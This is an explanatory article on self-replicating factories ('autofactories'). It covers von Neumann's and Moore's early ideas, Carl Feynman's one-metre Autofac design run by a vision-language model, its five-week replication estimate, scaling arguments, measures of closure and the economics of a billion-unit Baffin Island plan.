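# Autofactories: Self-Replicating Factories and the Problem of Machining Without People

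## What a self-replicating factory is

An autofactory is an automated factory that can make most of its own parts and assemble them into a working copy of itself. Nobody has built one. The idea rests on an ordinary fact about machine shops, the workshops that cut metal parts to order: a machine shop can make nearly every part of a machine shop. The conditions, according to Carl Feynman (2024), in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, are steel, a machinist and enough time. (Feynman's essay also contains the most detailed recent design for an autofactory, a one-metre cube that Feynman calls the Autofac.)

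Copying soon stalls if every new shop needs a human machinist, because training one takes years, however quickly the machines are built. If a machine does the machinist's work, the shop can build or buy that machine like any other, and the new shop can begin copying itself the day it starts up. The number of shops then doubles with each round of copying, so whether machining can be automated matters for how fast a whole economy could grow.

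### From drawing to finished part

Machining means shaping a part by cutting material away, mostly on lathes and mills. A lathe turns the part against a stationary tool, which suits round shapes, while a mill turns the tool, which suits flat faces, slots and holes.

A steel shaft for a small motor might be 100 mm long and 20 mm thick. One end narrows to 12 mm to form a seat for a bearing, and near the other end is a slot for a key, a small bar that stops a gear from slipping round the shaft. A designer draws the shaft in CAD (computer-aided design) software and gives each dimension a tolerance, the amount of error allowed. Most of the shaft could be off by a tenth of a millimetre without causing problems, but a common specification requires the bearing seat to be between 11.989 and 12.000 mm thick, a range about a sixth of the width of a human hair.

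CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software turns the design into a sequence of tool movements, and a CNC (computer numerical control) lathe carries them out. Before the lathe can start, someone has to saw off a length of bar, clamp it in the lathe's jaws, fit the right tools and enter the exact position of each tool's tip. Machinists call the clamping "workholding". The jaws must be tight enough to stop the bar shifting during the cut, but a thin part clamped too tightly springs out of shape when they open. For awkward shapes, the machinist first makes a fixture, a holder for that one part.

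The cutting edge is usually an insert, a small replaceable piece of tungsten carbide that screws onto a steel tool body. The metal comes off as chips, some in short curls and some in long, springy tangles that can wrap around the work. The lathe takes several heavy cuts, leaving the shaft slightly oversize, then finishes with a light one. As the insert wears, its edge recedes and each shaft comes out slightly thicker than the last, so someone measures the bearing seat and corrects the program by a few thousandths of a millimetre. The shaft then moves to the mill to have one slot cut, which requires new workholding and new tool positions. Someone scrapes off the burrs (sharp ridges the cutter leaves), washes the shaft and measures it again.

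The CNC machines did all the cutting here, and a person did nearly everything else. Feynman divides the work the same way, with CAM taking over control of motors and position sensors while a skilled machinist is still needed to clamp parts, notice problems and change the plan.

A machine need not be less precise than the machine that made it, so geometry, at least, does not rule out a shop that copies itself. *Cyclic fabrication systems* (Sitaker, 2020) collects many workshop techniques for preventing a decline from one copy to the next. Hardened steel cuts soft steel, which heat treatment then hardens into new cutting tools. Grinding can make a part more precise than the grinding wheel, because the part's shape depends much more on the wheel's motion than on its shape. Grinding three plates against one another with abrasive between them makes them flat, even if the shop has nothing flat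 to start with.

### What counts as an autofactory

The phrase "most of its own parts" keeps the definition from becoming trivial. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1966) warned that choosing parts that are too large and too capable defines the problem away. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, gives the extreme case of a robot that, under a careless definition, reproduces just by putting a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot.

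A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, materials and work that it can supply. The things it must get from outside, above all computer chips, are called vitamins. "Most" has no exact threshold, and a factory may supply most of its needs by mass but far less by value, since a kilogram of electronics costs far more than a kilogram of steel.

The remaining conditions are that the factory also does the assembly and that the routine work needs no people. The copy may differ from the original; Freitas and Gilbreath expected designers to improve or enlarge each new generation by remote control. A factory can replicate as a whole even if none of its machines can copy itself, as Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A lathe, for example, cannot make another lathe unaided.

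Several things that already exist resemble this. A lights-out factory is one that runs with nobody on the production floor. Freitas and Merkle describe an IBM plant in Texas where engineers stood by to support the machines but no human hand touched the product, which was keyboards. The plant did not make the machines that assemble keyboards, so however dark it was, there was only ever one of it. (They do note, a little playfully, that the factory's computers had keyboards.)

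A plant where robots build robots from bought parts is further from self-replication than it looks. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou where humanoid robots help build humanoid robots. Its planned capacity is more than 10,000 a year, or roughly one every ten minutes. The robots unload components, stack them on pallets, carry them, and work alongside robot arms in final assembly, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, in *Roboty tworzą roboty* (2026). The gears, actuators and sensors come from a dense network of Chinese suppliers, which a UBTech vice-president credits for the industry's success. People still work in the plant, and MixNews, in *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), notes that the company has not disclosed what share of the work the robots do on their own. The line would stop without its suppliers, and even with them it produces only robots,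 which are just one of the things a second plant would need.

Hobbyists' 3D printers also fall short of full self-replication. Some can print many of their own plastic brackets and gears, but a person has to buy the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble the printer.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine tools, is harder to classify. It machines parts for its own robots and machine tools in cells where robots tend the machines, and these cells can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. At a motor-parts factory that FANUC consolidated in June 2024, automation covers the whole process from material supply through machining, cleaning and inspection to shipping. FANUC robots therefore load machine tools that cut parts for more FANUC robots. This is part of self-replication, but FANUC doesn't meet the full definition because workers help to assemble some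 of the units, and no machining cell produces the magnets, copper wire and computer chips that a robot also contains.

The shortfall is a matter of degree, though the company's history suggests that the remaining gap closes slowly. Freitas and Merkle date its first nearly unmanned robot factory to January 1981. That plant lost money and eventually closed. In a successor that opened in 1998, a two-armed robot with a camera and force sensors assembled smaller robots, as long as someone supplied the parts.

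Freitas and Merkle would also count a factory as self-replicating if it contains every tool needed to make itself and lacks only its human operators. That is a reasonable way to classify machinery, but their broader definition includes any sufficiently well-stocked machine shop with a good crew. Self-replication then no longer implies fast growth, because crews do not double in a year.

### Where the idea came from

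Von Neumann set out the logic in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for posthumous publication. Von Neumann had to answer an old objection. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete description of itself. Since that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann imagined an automaton adrift among an unlimited supply of simple parts, and divided it into organs. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine X a coded description φ(X) specifies. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller, C, runs the other two in turn. In the version that leaves parent and offspring alike, C has B turn one description into three, then has A build X, which uses up one of them, and finally attaches one of the remaining two to the new machine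 and cuts it loose. Now let X be the automaton itself:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

There is no infinite regress, because the description does not have to contain itself. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. If the description also includes any other machine D, each round of copying produces a D as well, roughly as a factory makes a product.

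In the lectures, von Neumann also addressed the worry that each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, whereas living things have produced descendants more complicated than themselves. He proposed that machines below some minimum number of parts can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that this number was in the millions but admitted that he had no good estimate.

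Von Neumann conceded that all of this took the parts for granted, and that how they arise from real matter might be the more important half of the problem. An autofactory has to make its parts from real matter.

Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac", from which Feynman later borrowed the name, appeared in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. According to the plot summary in The World Dick Made's *Autofac*, automatic factories keep making consumer goods after a war and use up more and more of the country's resources. The survivors cannot switch the factories off, so they set them to fighting one another over raw materials. One factory seems to be destroyed, but underground it has begun to make miniature replicas of itself. The story was possibly influenced by von Neumann, according to History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication*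 (2013). Dick added the question of who stops such a system once it no longer needs people.

A year later the mathematician Edward F. Moore turned the idea into an economic proposal. In *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) thought von Neumann's machine would probably never exist, since it had no use except as a demonstration. Moore's machine would sit on a seashore, take its materials from air, sea water and sand and its energy from sunlight, and make wires, gears, screws and pipes before assembling them. Owners would harvest the machines for their materials, as farmers harvest cotton.

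Moore expected that enough time and money would solve the mechanical and electrical engineering problems. Moore thought the chemistry would be hardest, because every material on the parts list needs a process to make it and equipment to run that process, and therefore advised keeping the list short, even if that made the factory somewhat less efficient. If a short list of easily made materials was enough, Moore guessed the project would take five or ten years of design work and $50 million to $75 million. Otherwise, Moore guessed it would take decades and hundreds of millions of dollars.

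The closest ancestor of Feynman's machine shop is a workshop that Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, proposed in a 1957 lecture in Berlin. Taylor and Dorin (2020) recount in *From Idea to Reality* that Zuse's workshop would have enough kinds of machines to copy every one of them, and that he then asked for the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could grow. He called this starting workshop the "technical germ-cell". The lecture did not cover how to control the process. Decades later, in remarks that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Zuse recalled that the idea had met "complete opposition".

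The 1980 NASA study was the first of these to treat the subject as the engineering of a whole factory. Freitas, Gilbreath and their colleagues proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would grow and copy itself using local materials and established processes. They first argued that keeping people on the Moon is expensive and dangerous, and that any lunar factory will eventually exhaust its ore or wear out. A crew would then have to return and rebuild it, unless the factory could build its own successor. They pointed out that von Neumann's automaton is supplied with rather sophisticated parts, so they made closure a central problem. A system achieves closure if it can supply every material, part and assembly technique that its own operation requires. They also offered a method for finding and closing the gaps, which is iterative because a machine added to fill one gap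 has parts that must also be supplied.

### Doubling time

Moore proposed judging self-replicating machines by how long a population of them takes to double. An ordinary factory produces goods at a constant rate, while a self-replicating factory increases the number of factories making copies.

If an autofactory and each of its copies build one new copy a year, there will be 2 autofactories after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. A construction firm that built one factory a year would have 11 after ten years, counting the first. After thirty years there would be more than a billion autofactories, which is the figure Moore gives. Moore also warns that machines multiplying at that rate would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

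If a stock of machines grows at a continuous rate g per year, then N₀ machines become N₀eᵍᵗ after t years. The stock has doubled when eᵍᵗ = 2, so the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

The yearly copying above corresponds to g = 0.69. Money at 5% interest takes about 14 years to double. Moore judged self-replicating machines against compound interest. He considered a machine that doubled in six months or a year a great success, and one that grew no faster than interest a poor investment. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the number of robots made worldwide each year, in ordinary factories with human workers, doubles about every three years on average, or g ≈ 0.23.

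Breakdowns lengthen the doubling time, and Moore insisted on counting them. If a tenth of the autofactories fail each year just after building their copies, 100 become 190 in a year instead of 200. The doubling time rises from 12 months to about 13, and a single factory becomes an expected 613 factories after ten years, instead of 1,024.

Vitamins such as computer chips can slow growth more than breakdowns do. A stock of factories that doubles every year needs twice as many chips every year. If chip production grows by only 10% a year, then once the autofactories are using all the chips available to them, their number can also grow by only about 10% a year, and doubling takes about seven years instead of one.

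## A worked design: Carl Feynman's Autofac

Feynman's Autofac buys all its electronics, including computer chips, and makes almost everything else from steel. The most important number is therefore how long it takes to make one copy of itself, which Feynman estimates at five weeks in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*.

In the 1970s, Feynman came across an old *Scientific American* article about self-reproducing factory boats, evidently Moore's. A few years ago he tried to design such a boat himself, with a windmill on deck and a machine shop below. He couldn't make the energy supply work, even with the gales of the Southern Ocean, so he dropped the boat and kept the machine shop, which became Autofac.

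### What is in the box

The Autofac looks like a metal shed, one metre on each side, with a little door at each end. It weighs about 50 kg and draws 3 kW of electricity continuously. Material goes in at the front, and finished parts and cans of waste come out at the back.

To copy itself, the Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It first builds an empty shed against its own back door, to keep the rain out, then spends about a month making and installing the contents. Someone can then carry the second Autofac away. About 10 kg of scrap and used lubricant remains, which is very little for a machine shop. Lubricant and cutting fluid make up 6% of the package, or about 4 kg, so only about 6 kg of the 55 kg of steel can end up as chips. This means the castings must arrive close to their final shape.

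The tools are about a fifth the size of ordinary ones. A computer-controlled three-axis mill and a computer-controlled two-axis lathe do most of the cutting. A grinder sharpens the tools and, with an attachment, makes ball bearings. Other attachments let the lathe wind motor coils and roll screw threads. There is an oven for heat treatment, a machine for drawing wire and another for rolling sheet.

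A two-armed robot 30 cm tall on a mobile base does everything else. Feynman gives it hand-operated equipment where he can. The arbor press, which pushes shafts into holes, is a big lever the robot pulls, and the robot also turns the rotary axis used for cutting gears. He reasons that once the arms are there, single-purpose motors add nothing, and that one camera costs much less than dozens of simple sensors.

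A vision-language model, an AI that takes in both images and text, controls the Autofac, mostly from a distant data centre. When Feynman was writing in 2024, such models could do short manual jobs like folding laundry, but they were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise control. He therefore leaves these to ordinary software, using a calculator for arithmetic, CAM for tool movements, and project-planning software to keep the list of thousands of tasks. The model picks the next task and attempts it, then either crosses it off or adds a new task to fix whatever went wrong.

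If the model can't solve a problem, it sends the problem to a person. The answer has to reach every other Autofac too, because the number of people available to help will not double every five weeks. Feynman isn't sure how to update the model while it is in use.

He would use metalworking books for training, including some more than a century old, along with the many videos in which machinists explain their work. The best and most expensive data would come from people describing their thoughts while operating an Autofac by remote control. Running costs should be lower than this suggests, because much of machining is waiting for a cut to finish. A data centre that serves many Autofacs can direct its computing power to the few that have problems.

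When it isn't copying itself, the Autofac would earn money by making small metal parts to order from customers' CAD files.

### Five weeks per copy

The estimate starts from a shop with a person in it. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1980 William Bradley, a consultant at NASA headquarters, studied whether such a shop could copy itself and concluded that it could, given knowledgeable operators and adequate raw materials. Feynman wanted to know how long the copying would take.

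Feynman estimates the labour needed to build a shop's machines from their prices. He takes the cost of all the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel in them, and treats the rest as wages. To illustrate with invented figures, if the machines cost $100,000 and contain $6,000 worth of steel, the other $94,000 counts as wages, roughly the cost of employing a machinist for a year. Feynman's own estimate is also about one machinist-year. A professional machinist agreed, which Feynman describes as weak evidence that the figure isn't wildly off.

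He then makes three adjustments. Machines a fifth of the size should work five times as fast. A robot can work all 168 hours of the week instead of about 40, which makes the job about four times faster again. The robot is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year, or about five weeks

That allows ten doublings a year, which turn one Autofac into 1,024. Growth over a year is extremely sensitive to the inputs because they determine the number of doublings. If clumsiness multiplies the time by ten instead of two, a copy takes half a year, and one Autofac becomes four in a year instead of 1,024.

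The machinist-year estimate is too high in that the price of a machine also covers transport, marketing and profit. But it may be too low because prices reflect what specialised factories can do, and a small general-purpose shop may need far more labour to make the same part. Feynman included machines for making wire, sheet, screws, bearings and motor windings to reduce this labour, but he concedes that he may have forgotten other "marvelous machines" that save a lot of work.

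The core of an electric motor is a stack of thin steel plates, which factories cut out with dies. A commenter on the essay objected that milling each plate individually would take "eternity". Feynman agreed that milling them would be madness and pointed to his sheet-rolling machine. But rolling produces only the sheet, and cutting each plate's slotted outline quickly still takes a punch and die, which the Autofac would have to make first.

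Wear matters much less than labour. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out. Suppose seven is the maximum, and let bₙ be the number built in round n. The machines doing the building are all those built in the previous seven rounds, so

bₙ = bₙ₋₁ + bₙ₋₂ + … + bₙ₋₇

If the number built grows by a factor x each round, then x⁷ = x⁶ + x⁵ + … + x + 1, which gives x ≈ 1.992, compared with exactly 2 without wear. After ten rounds there are 1,004 working Autofacs instead of 1,024. The loss is small because a population that doubles every round consists mostly of new machines, and fewer than one in a hundred would be old enough to retire. Even a limit of two copies per machine would allow growth by a factor of 1.62 per round, but with a limit of one, each machine would only replace itself.

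### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

The factor of five for size is the least familiar step. Suppose every length in a machine shop, L, shrinks in proportion, including the parts it makes, while the cutting edge moves through the metal at the same speed v. The volume of metal to remove falls as L³. The rate of removal is the cross-section of the cut times the speed, and the cross-section falls as L². So

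time = volume ÷ cutting rate ∝ L³ ÷ (L² × v) ∝ L

At a fifth of the size, each part contains 1/125 as much metal and the machine removes metal 1/25 as fast, so the job takes a fifth of the time. The robot's movements also take a fifth of the time, because its hand travels a fifth as far at the same speed. The small machine bends no more in proportion to its size, because the cutting force and the cross-section of the steel that resists it both fall as L². The lathe must spin five times as fast to maintain the cutting speed, because the circumference of the work is a fifth as large.

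125 Autofacs weigh as much as one full-sized shop and cut five times as much metal. In the comments, Feynman compares starting with a single 50 kg Autofac to starting with a single 6,250 kg shop, also run by a robot. The shop would take about 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year there would be about 1,000 Autofacs and four shops, and the Autofacs together would weigh twice as much as the shops. After two years they would weigh 500 times as much.

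That was his reply to a commenter who saw the one-metre cube as a leftover from space exploration, where every kilogram is expensive to launch. Container ships can carry far more, so the commenter would have started with a factory a thousand times larger, with room for carbide tools, more alloys and its own lubricant plant. Feynman accepts that the small version is less efficient, but he cares about replication time, provided that the output is worth more than the inputs. He would do most of the copying at the smallest scale and enlarge only at the end, which is possible because each Autofac can build a somewhat larger one. He would have gone smaller still, but he expected that to need techniques that only watchmakers use.

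Feynman mentions motors and ovens as exceptions to the rule. At the same current density and magnetic field, the force from a motor's windings falls with their volume, by a factor of 125, while the cutting force falls by a factor of only 25, so the motors must be proportionally larger. A small oven has more surface for each kilogram of steel inside it, so it loses relatively more heat. Neither problem looks fatal, because the oven is a small part of the shop and small motors are easier to cool.

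Thinking time may be a more serious problem. Deciding how to clamp a part, or waiting for a person to answer a question, takes as long for a small part as for a large one. If a fifth of the original year's work is thinking time, shrinking the shop reduces the total to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of what it was, instead of 0.2. A copy then takes over nine weeks, and a year's growth falls from about a thousandfold to less than fiftyfold.

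A scaled-down machine keeps the same accuracy only in proportion to its size. The shaft described earlier had a 12 mm bearing seat that could vary by 11 thousandths of a millimetre. At a fifth of the size, the seat is 2.4 mm thick and may vary by 2.2 thousandths. Standard tables for the same class of fit allow about 6 thousandths on a shaft that thin, so in ordinary engineering practice tolerances shrink more slowly than parts. Bending shrinks with the machine, but dust and the roundness of a worn cutting edge do not. The Autofac could use looser fits, which would somewhat reduce performance, or spend longer on grinding and measuring.

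Shrinking the shop speeds up the steelwork but greatly increases the electronics needed per tonne of machinery. Each Autofac needs its own cameras, radio and motor controllers however small it is, so 125 Autofacs need about 125 sets, while one large shop needs one. If the supply of computer chips limits growth, smaller machines make the shortage worse.

Freitas and Merkle offer a partial check. They also expect replication time to be proportional to length for a given design, which is the same as the cube root of mass. They then plotted replication time against mass for 126 biological species and nine artificial replicators, most of them proposals, and fitted a trend line:

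t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. For 50 kg the line gives about a year and a half, 15 times Feynman's estimate. That isn't decisive, since the data span nearly 20 orders of magnitude in size, and complexity and bought-in parts also affect the time. The same formula gives about five years for the full-sized shop, against Feynman's half a year, so most of the disagreement was there before he shrank anything. If replication time did follow the fourth root of mass, shrinking the shop would make it 3.3 times faster instead of five, and a copy would take about eight weeks.

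Freitas and Merkle concluded that few investors would pay skilled people to operate machinery of this kind remotely for the 2 to 20 years that a millionfold expansion, or about 20 doublings, would take, because the factory would be obsolete by the end. Feynman's design would copy itself in five weeks, so 20 doublings would take about two years, the bottom of their range. He also hopes to need far fewer operators.

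In a May 2026 discussion, Feynman extended the argument to how quickly a fully automated economy could double. He claimed that most industrial processes run N times faster when they are N times smaller, with ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions. Again taking N = 5, he estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. He proposed keeping most of the economy at the reduced scale and using a small fraction of it to make full-sized goods, but left the best split to economists.

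The claim is much weaker for an economy than for a machine shop. Participants in that discussion found that requirements for different resources scale with different powers of N, from N⁰ to N³. A tonne of small machines contains the same amount of steel as a tonne of large ones (N⁰), but it has N³ times as many parts to inspect and assemble. Many chemical reactions take just as long in a smaller vessel. Feynman's plan for expansion depends on a steel mill that he says cannot be small.

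### The Baffin Island plan

Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, is larger than California and has about 15,000 inhabitants and one iron mine. It is usually below freezing and always windy. Feynman would avoid places of natural beauty or local economic importance. He estimates that this leaves 400,000 km², enough for more than a billion Autofacs.

Feynman would start with one Autofac. For the first year, people supply electricity, steel and "starter packs", which hold the parts an Autofac can't make. By the end of that year there are about a thousand Autofacs, and they begin to build windmills and a steel mill. After two more years and a billion starter packs, there are a billion Autofacs. Each pack weighs about a kilogram, so this means shipping a million tonnes of packs, half of it in the last five weeks.

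The steel mill would heat iron-rich rock until it is white-hot and blow hydrogen through it. Iron gives up its oxygen before most other elements do, leaving a metallic sponge to melt, mix with carbon and pour into moulds. The hydrogen would come from splitting water, and the carbon from carbon dioxide in the air. Feynman hadn't worked out how much electricity this would take and hoped it wouldn't be too much. His hope looks reasonable for the hydrogen, at least. Freeing 55 kg of iron takes about 3 kg of hydrogen, which an electrolyser can make with roughly 150 kWh, or about 6% of the 2,600 kWh or so that an Autofac uses while building one copy.

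A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that each batch must be at least a cubic metre. That is nearly eight tonnes, enough for about 140 Autofacs, which he rounds down to 100. A mill making five batches a day for 30 days would supply 15,000 Autofacs, each needing one load of steel a month. A billion Autofacs would need about 67,000 mills, so the mills have to multiply almost as fast as the Autofacs.

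Feynman first wrote that a windmill's power rises with the fifth power of its height, which would favour a few giant windmills. A commenter corrected him. The area that the blades sweep rises as the square of the height. Wind speed rises only as about the 1/7 power of height, and power depends on the cube of wind speed, so

power ∝ h² × (h^(1/7))³ = h^(17/7) ≈ h^2.4

Doubling the height therefore gives about 5.4 times the power, not 32 times, and takes about eight times the material if the proportions stay the same. Feynman accepted this and asked why real windmills are so big. It is partly because designers have kept their weight from rising that fast, but mainly because large windmills need less labour per unit of energy to build and maintain. Robots would reduce that advantage, so an Autofac colony might do well with many small windmills.

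The windmills' weight is a bigger problem than their height. A typical 1.5 MW wind turbine weighs about 160 tonnes with its tower and produces perhaps 0.5 MW on average. At that ratio, supplying 3 kW to one Autofac would take about a tonne of windmill, 20 times the Autofac's own weight. Tower sections need much less machining than a lathe does, so the work would not be 20 times greater, but the five weeks include none of it. A steel mill that also supplied the windmills would support only about a thousand new Autofacs a month. Space is also a problem, because a billion Autofacs on 400,000 km² would need 7.5 watts from each square metre, and large wind farms seldom average more than about three.

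Other commenters pointed out drawbacks of the site. Sea ice makes shipping difficult for much of the year, and temperatures differ by about 40 °C between winter and summer. If ice stopped the ships for six months, the Autofacs would double five times, so the site would need 31 starter packs in storage for every Autofac working at the start of winter.

Feynman says that with a billion Autofacs, about a third of the Earth's industrial capacity would be available for other work. That is about right by weight of steel, since the Autofacs could process some 550 million tonnes a year and the world makes about 1.9 billion. He suggests removing carbon dioxide from the air, or lowering sea levels by pumping seawater onto the land to freeze. He adds "Nothing can possibly go wrong" to his last suggestion, which is to hand control of the Autofacs to AI.

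### How capable the AI would have to be

Feynman thinks "subhuman (hence non-dangerous)" AI could run something like the Autofac. The factory would then provide material abundance without superhuman AI, and so reduce the pressure to build such AI. When a reader suggested that an Autofac might convince people they don't need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, Feynman wrote that this was why he was pursuing the scheme, even though he thinks there is a substantial chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

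Another commenter on Feynman's essay disagreed. A reader had compared the plan to Factorio, a video game about building automated factories in which nothing wears out or needs cleaning. The comparison reminded the commenter how many picky details a real factory involves, and the commenter concluded that the plan is "infeasible unless the controlling AI is near or above AGI". The commenter also expected that much else would be changing by the time anyone could launch the project.

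An AI slightly below human level would fit both views. But the Autofac can be an alternative to advanced AI only if it works with AI well below human level, which the commenter's view makes unlikely. Both views could still be partly right. A limited AI might be able to run a design that people had already debugged, but finding and fixing the thousands of faults in a new design might take a much more capable one.

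If AI can do that development work, the case for such a simple machine also changes. The commenter who wanted a larger factory argued that AI able to replace machinists might soon replace design engineers too. Complex factories would then be easy to design, and a superintelligent AI would probably ship parts to Baffin Island from an elaborate world economy instead of covering the island with identical sheds. Feynman replied that he simplified the design mainly to shorten replication time, and only secondarily to save design effort. Easier design doesn't refute that reply, but it makes the five-week estimate more important, because speed would then be the small Autofac's main remaining advantage.

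## How much of itself the factory must make

An Autofac makes most of itself by weight, but none of its electronics. It could fairly count as either 92% or 10% self-sufficient, depending on how one measures closure.

### Measuring closure

Closure by mass is the weight of what a factory supplies divided by the weight of everything that goes into a copy. Closure by part count is the same ratio for the number of parts, and closure by value is the same ratio for their cost.

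In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Feynman puts an Autofac's inputs at 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, by weight. The last 2% covers copper wire, furnace clay, grinding wheels, abrasive powder, insulation, welding tips, paint and all the electronics. A 60 kg package would therefore hold about 55 kg of steel, 3.6 kg of lubricant and cutting fluid, and 1.2 kg of the rest. Once the Autofacs have a steel mill, they supply 92% of the package's weight themselves.

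Suppose that steel costs $2 a kilogram, lubricant costs $5 a kilogram, and the last 1.2 kg costs $1,000, since it must include cameras, a radio and a controller for every motor. The package then costs about $1,130, of which steel is $110, so the same Autofacs supply about 10% of it by value. Even if the last 1.2 kg cost only $100, steel would be just under half of the total.

These figures leave out the work of turning the package into a machine, which the Autofac does itself. At today's prices that work is probably worth far more than the vitamins, so counting it would make the Autofac look much closer to closed. But as Autofacs multiply, machining should get cheaper and electronics may not, so closure measured by value would fall. One commenter on Feynman's essay would instead measure effort, by sale value or by the number of people employed. Transforming steel earns little because it is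 easy, so the commenter expected a billion Autofacs to be worth much less than a quick estimate suggests. Feynman agreed that the vitamins are far more valuable per kilogram.

The 2% also looks low. Feynman got his proportions by scaling down the whole US economy, and was surprised by how much of it was steel. But the United States uses roughly 1.8 million tonnes of copper a year and somewhat under 100 million tonnes of steel, so copper alone would take up nearly all of the 2%. Most of that copper goes into buildings and power lines, which an Autofac doesn't have, but an Autofac is full of electric motors, which also need a good deal of copper.

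None of the three measures covers control. An Autofac stops without the AI model's instructions, even though they weigh nothing. Freitas and Merkle treat such information as a separate requirement, information closure, alongside closure in matter and energy. They also recount three tests from the 1980 NASA study: whether a factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory that mills the thin plates of a motor core one by one can make the part, but too slowly to pass the third test.

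### Comparing the published figures

RepRap is a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of Bath University conceived to print as many of its own parts as possible. It is the only machine in this comparison that anyone has built. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the first successful copy. On 29 May 2008 a printer assembled from another printer's parts made a part of its own, a belt tensioner, in about twenty minutes.

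The printer made 48% of its parts by count if fasteners are excluded, but only 13% if they are included, because nuts, bolts and washers were 73% of all the parts. Jones and colleagues point out that gluing the parts together would have removed most of the fasteners but made the printer harder to repair. Gluing would also have sharply raised closure by count, even though the printer would have made nothing new. The count also depends on whether a circuit board is treated as one part or several hundred.

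In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) thought that design changes could raise the 48% to 67%, and that three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could raise it to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics. The RepRap website later gave a figure of 70%, with computer chips still bought in. A person assembles the printer in every case.

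The NASA study's figure measures something else. Freitas and Zachary (1981) asked how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in a copy of itself. For an element n, the soil needed per kilogram of factory is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory, Iₙ its share of the soil, and Eₙ the fraction that processing recovers, which they took to be 0.93. If an element is 0.1% of the factory and 0.001% of the soil, then Rₙ is about 108 kg. A factory that processed only 10 kg of soil for each kilogram of itself would get less than a tenth of what it needed of that element. Its total closure by mass would fall by only 0.09 percentage points, even if nothing worked without the element.

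They found that 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory was enough for more than 90% closure. Reaching 100% took 45 kg for the lunar factory as designed, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10%.

A computer chip is mostly silicon, which is abundant in lunar soil, so this method counts the chip as nearly closed. The method shows that the ingredients are available, but not whether the factory can turn them into parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, says that a rigorous answer to that question would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work, and offers a plausibility argument instead. The 100-ton factory would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, mostly ordinary ones such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses. Plaster casting,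 vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining should be able to make most of them. Casting a million parts in a year would require a new mould about every 30 seconds. RepRap's designers, by contrast, rejected every process that needs a laser, partly because a printer was unlikely to be able to make one.

A later proposal for lunar industry is more directly comparable to the Autofac. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) list the machines they would land first. These weigh about 7.7 tonnes, including 390 kg (5%) of electronics. The early generations would also import their assembly robots whole, which raises the imported share to about 10%.

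| Design | What the figure counts | Share the system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Autofac with steel mill (proposed) | Mass of inputs | 92% |
| NASA lunar factory (proposed) | Mass of chemical elements | Over 90% easily, 100% with much more soil |
| Metzger and colleagues' early machines (proposed) | Mass of machines | 90–95% |
| RepRap in 2008 (built) | Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| RepRap in 2008 (built) | Number of all parts | 13% |

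The proposals all score 90% or more by mass because machines consist mostly of heavy structural parts. RepRap might also score well if it could print its steel rods. The 90–96% often quoted for space manufacturing does not independently confirm these scores, because Freitas and Merkle trace it to studies of factories that did not copy themselves.

### The price of a billion starter packs

The million tonnes of starter packs in the Baffin Island plan don't include lubricant. Feynman describes the pack as holding everything that isn't steel, but a one-kilogram pack has no room for lubricant. Lubricant brings the total to nearly 5 million tonnes.

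A billion packs cost $1 trillion at $1,000 each, or $100 billion at $100 each. For comparison, worldwide sales of computer chips were about $630 billion in 2024. The timing is harder to manage than the total, because half of the packs must arrive in the last five weeks. At the higher price, that means finding $500 billion in those five weeks.

A smartphone also contains cameras, a radio and a processor, and the world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, or roughly 120 million every five weeks. If manufacturers could make starter packs at the same rate, the number of Autofacs would double every five weeks until it reached about 120 million, then grow by at most 120 million every five weeks. Getting from there to a billion would take about 37 weeks instead of 15, and the next doubling would take about 42. Improving the Autofac's lathe would not help, because the supply of packs would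 limit growth. If there were few pack makers, they could also raise the price until a new Autofac was barely worth building.

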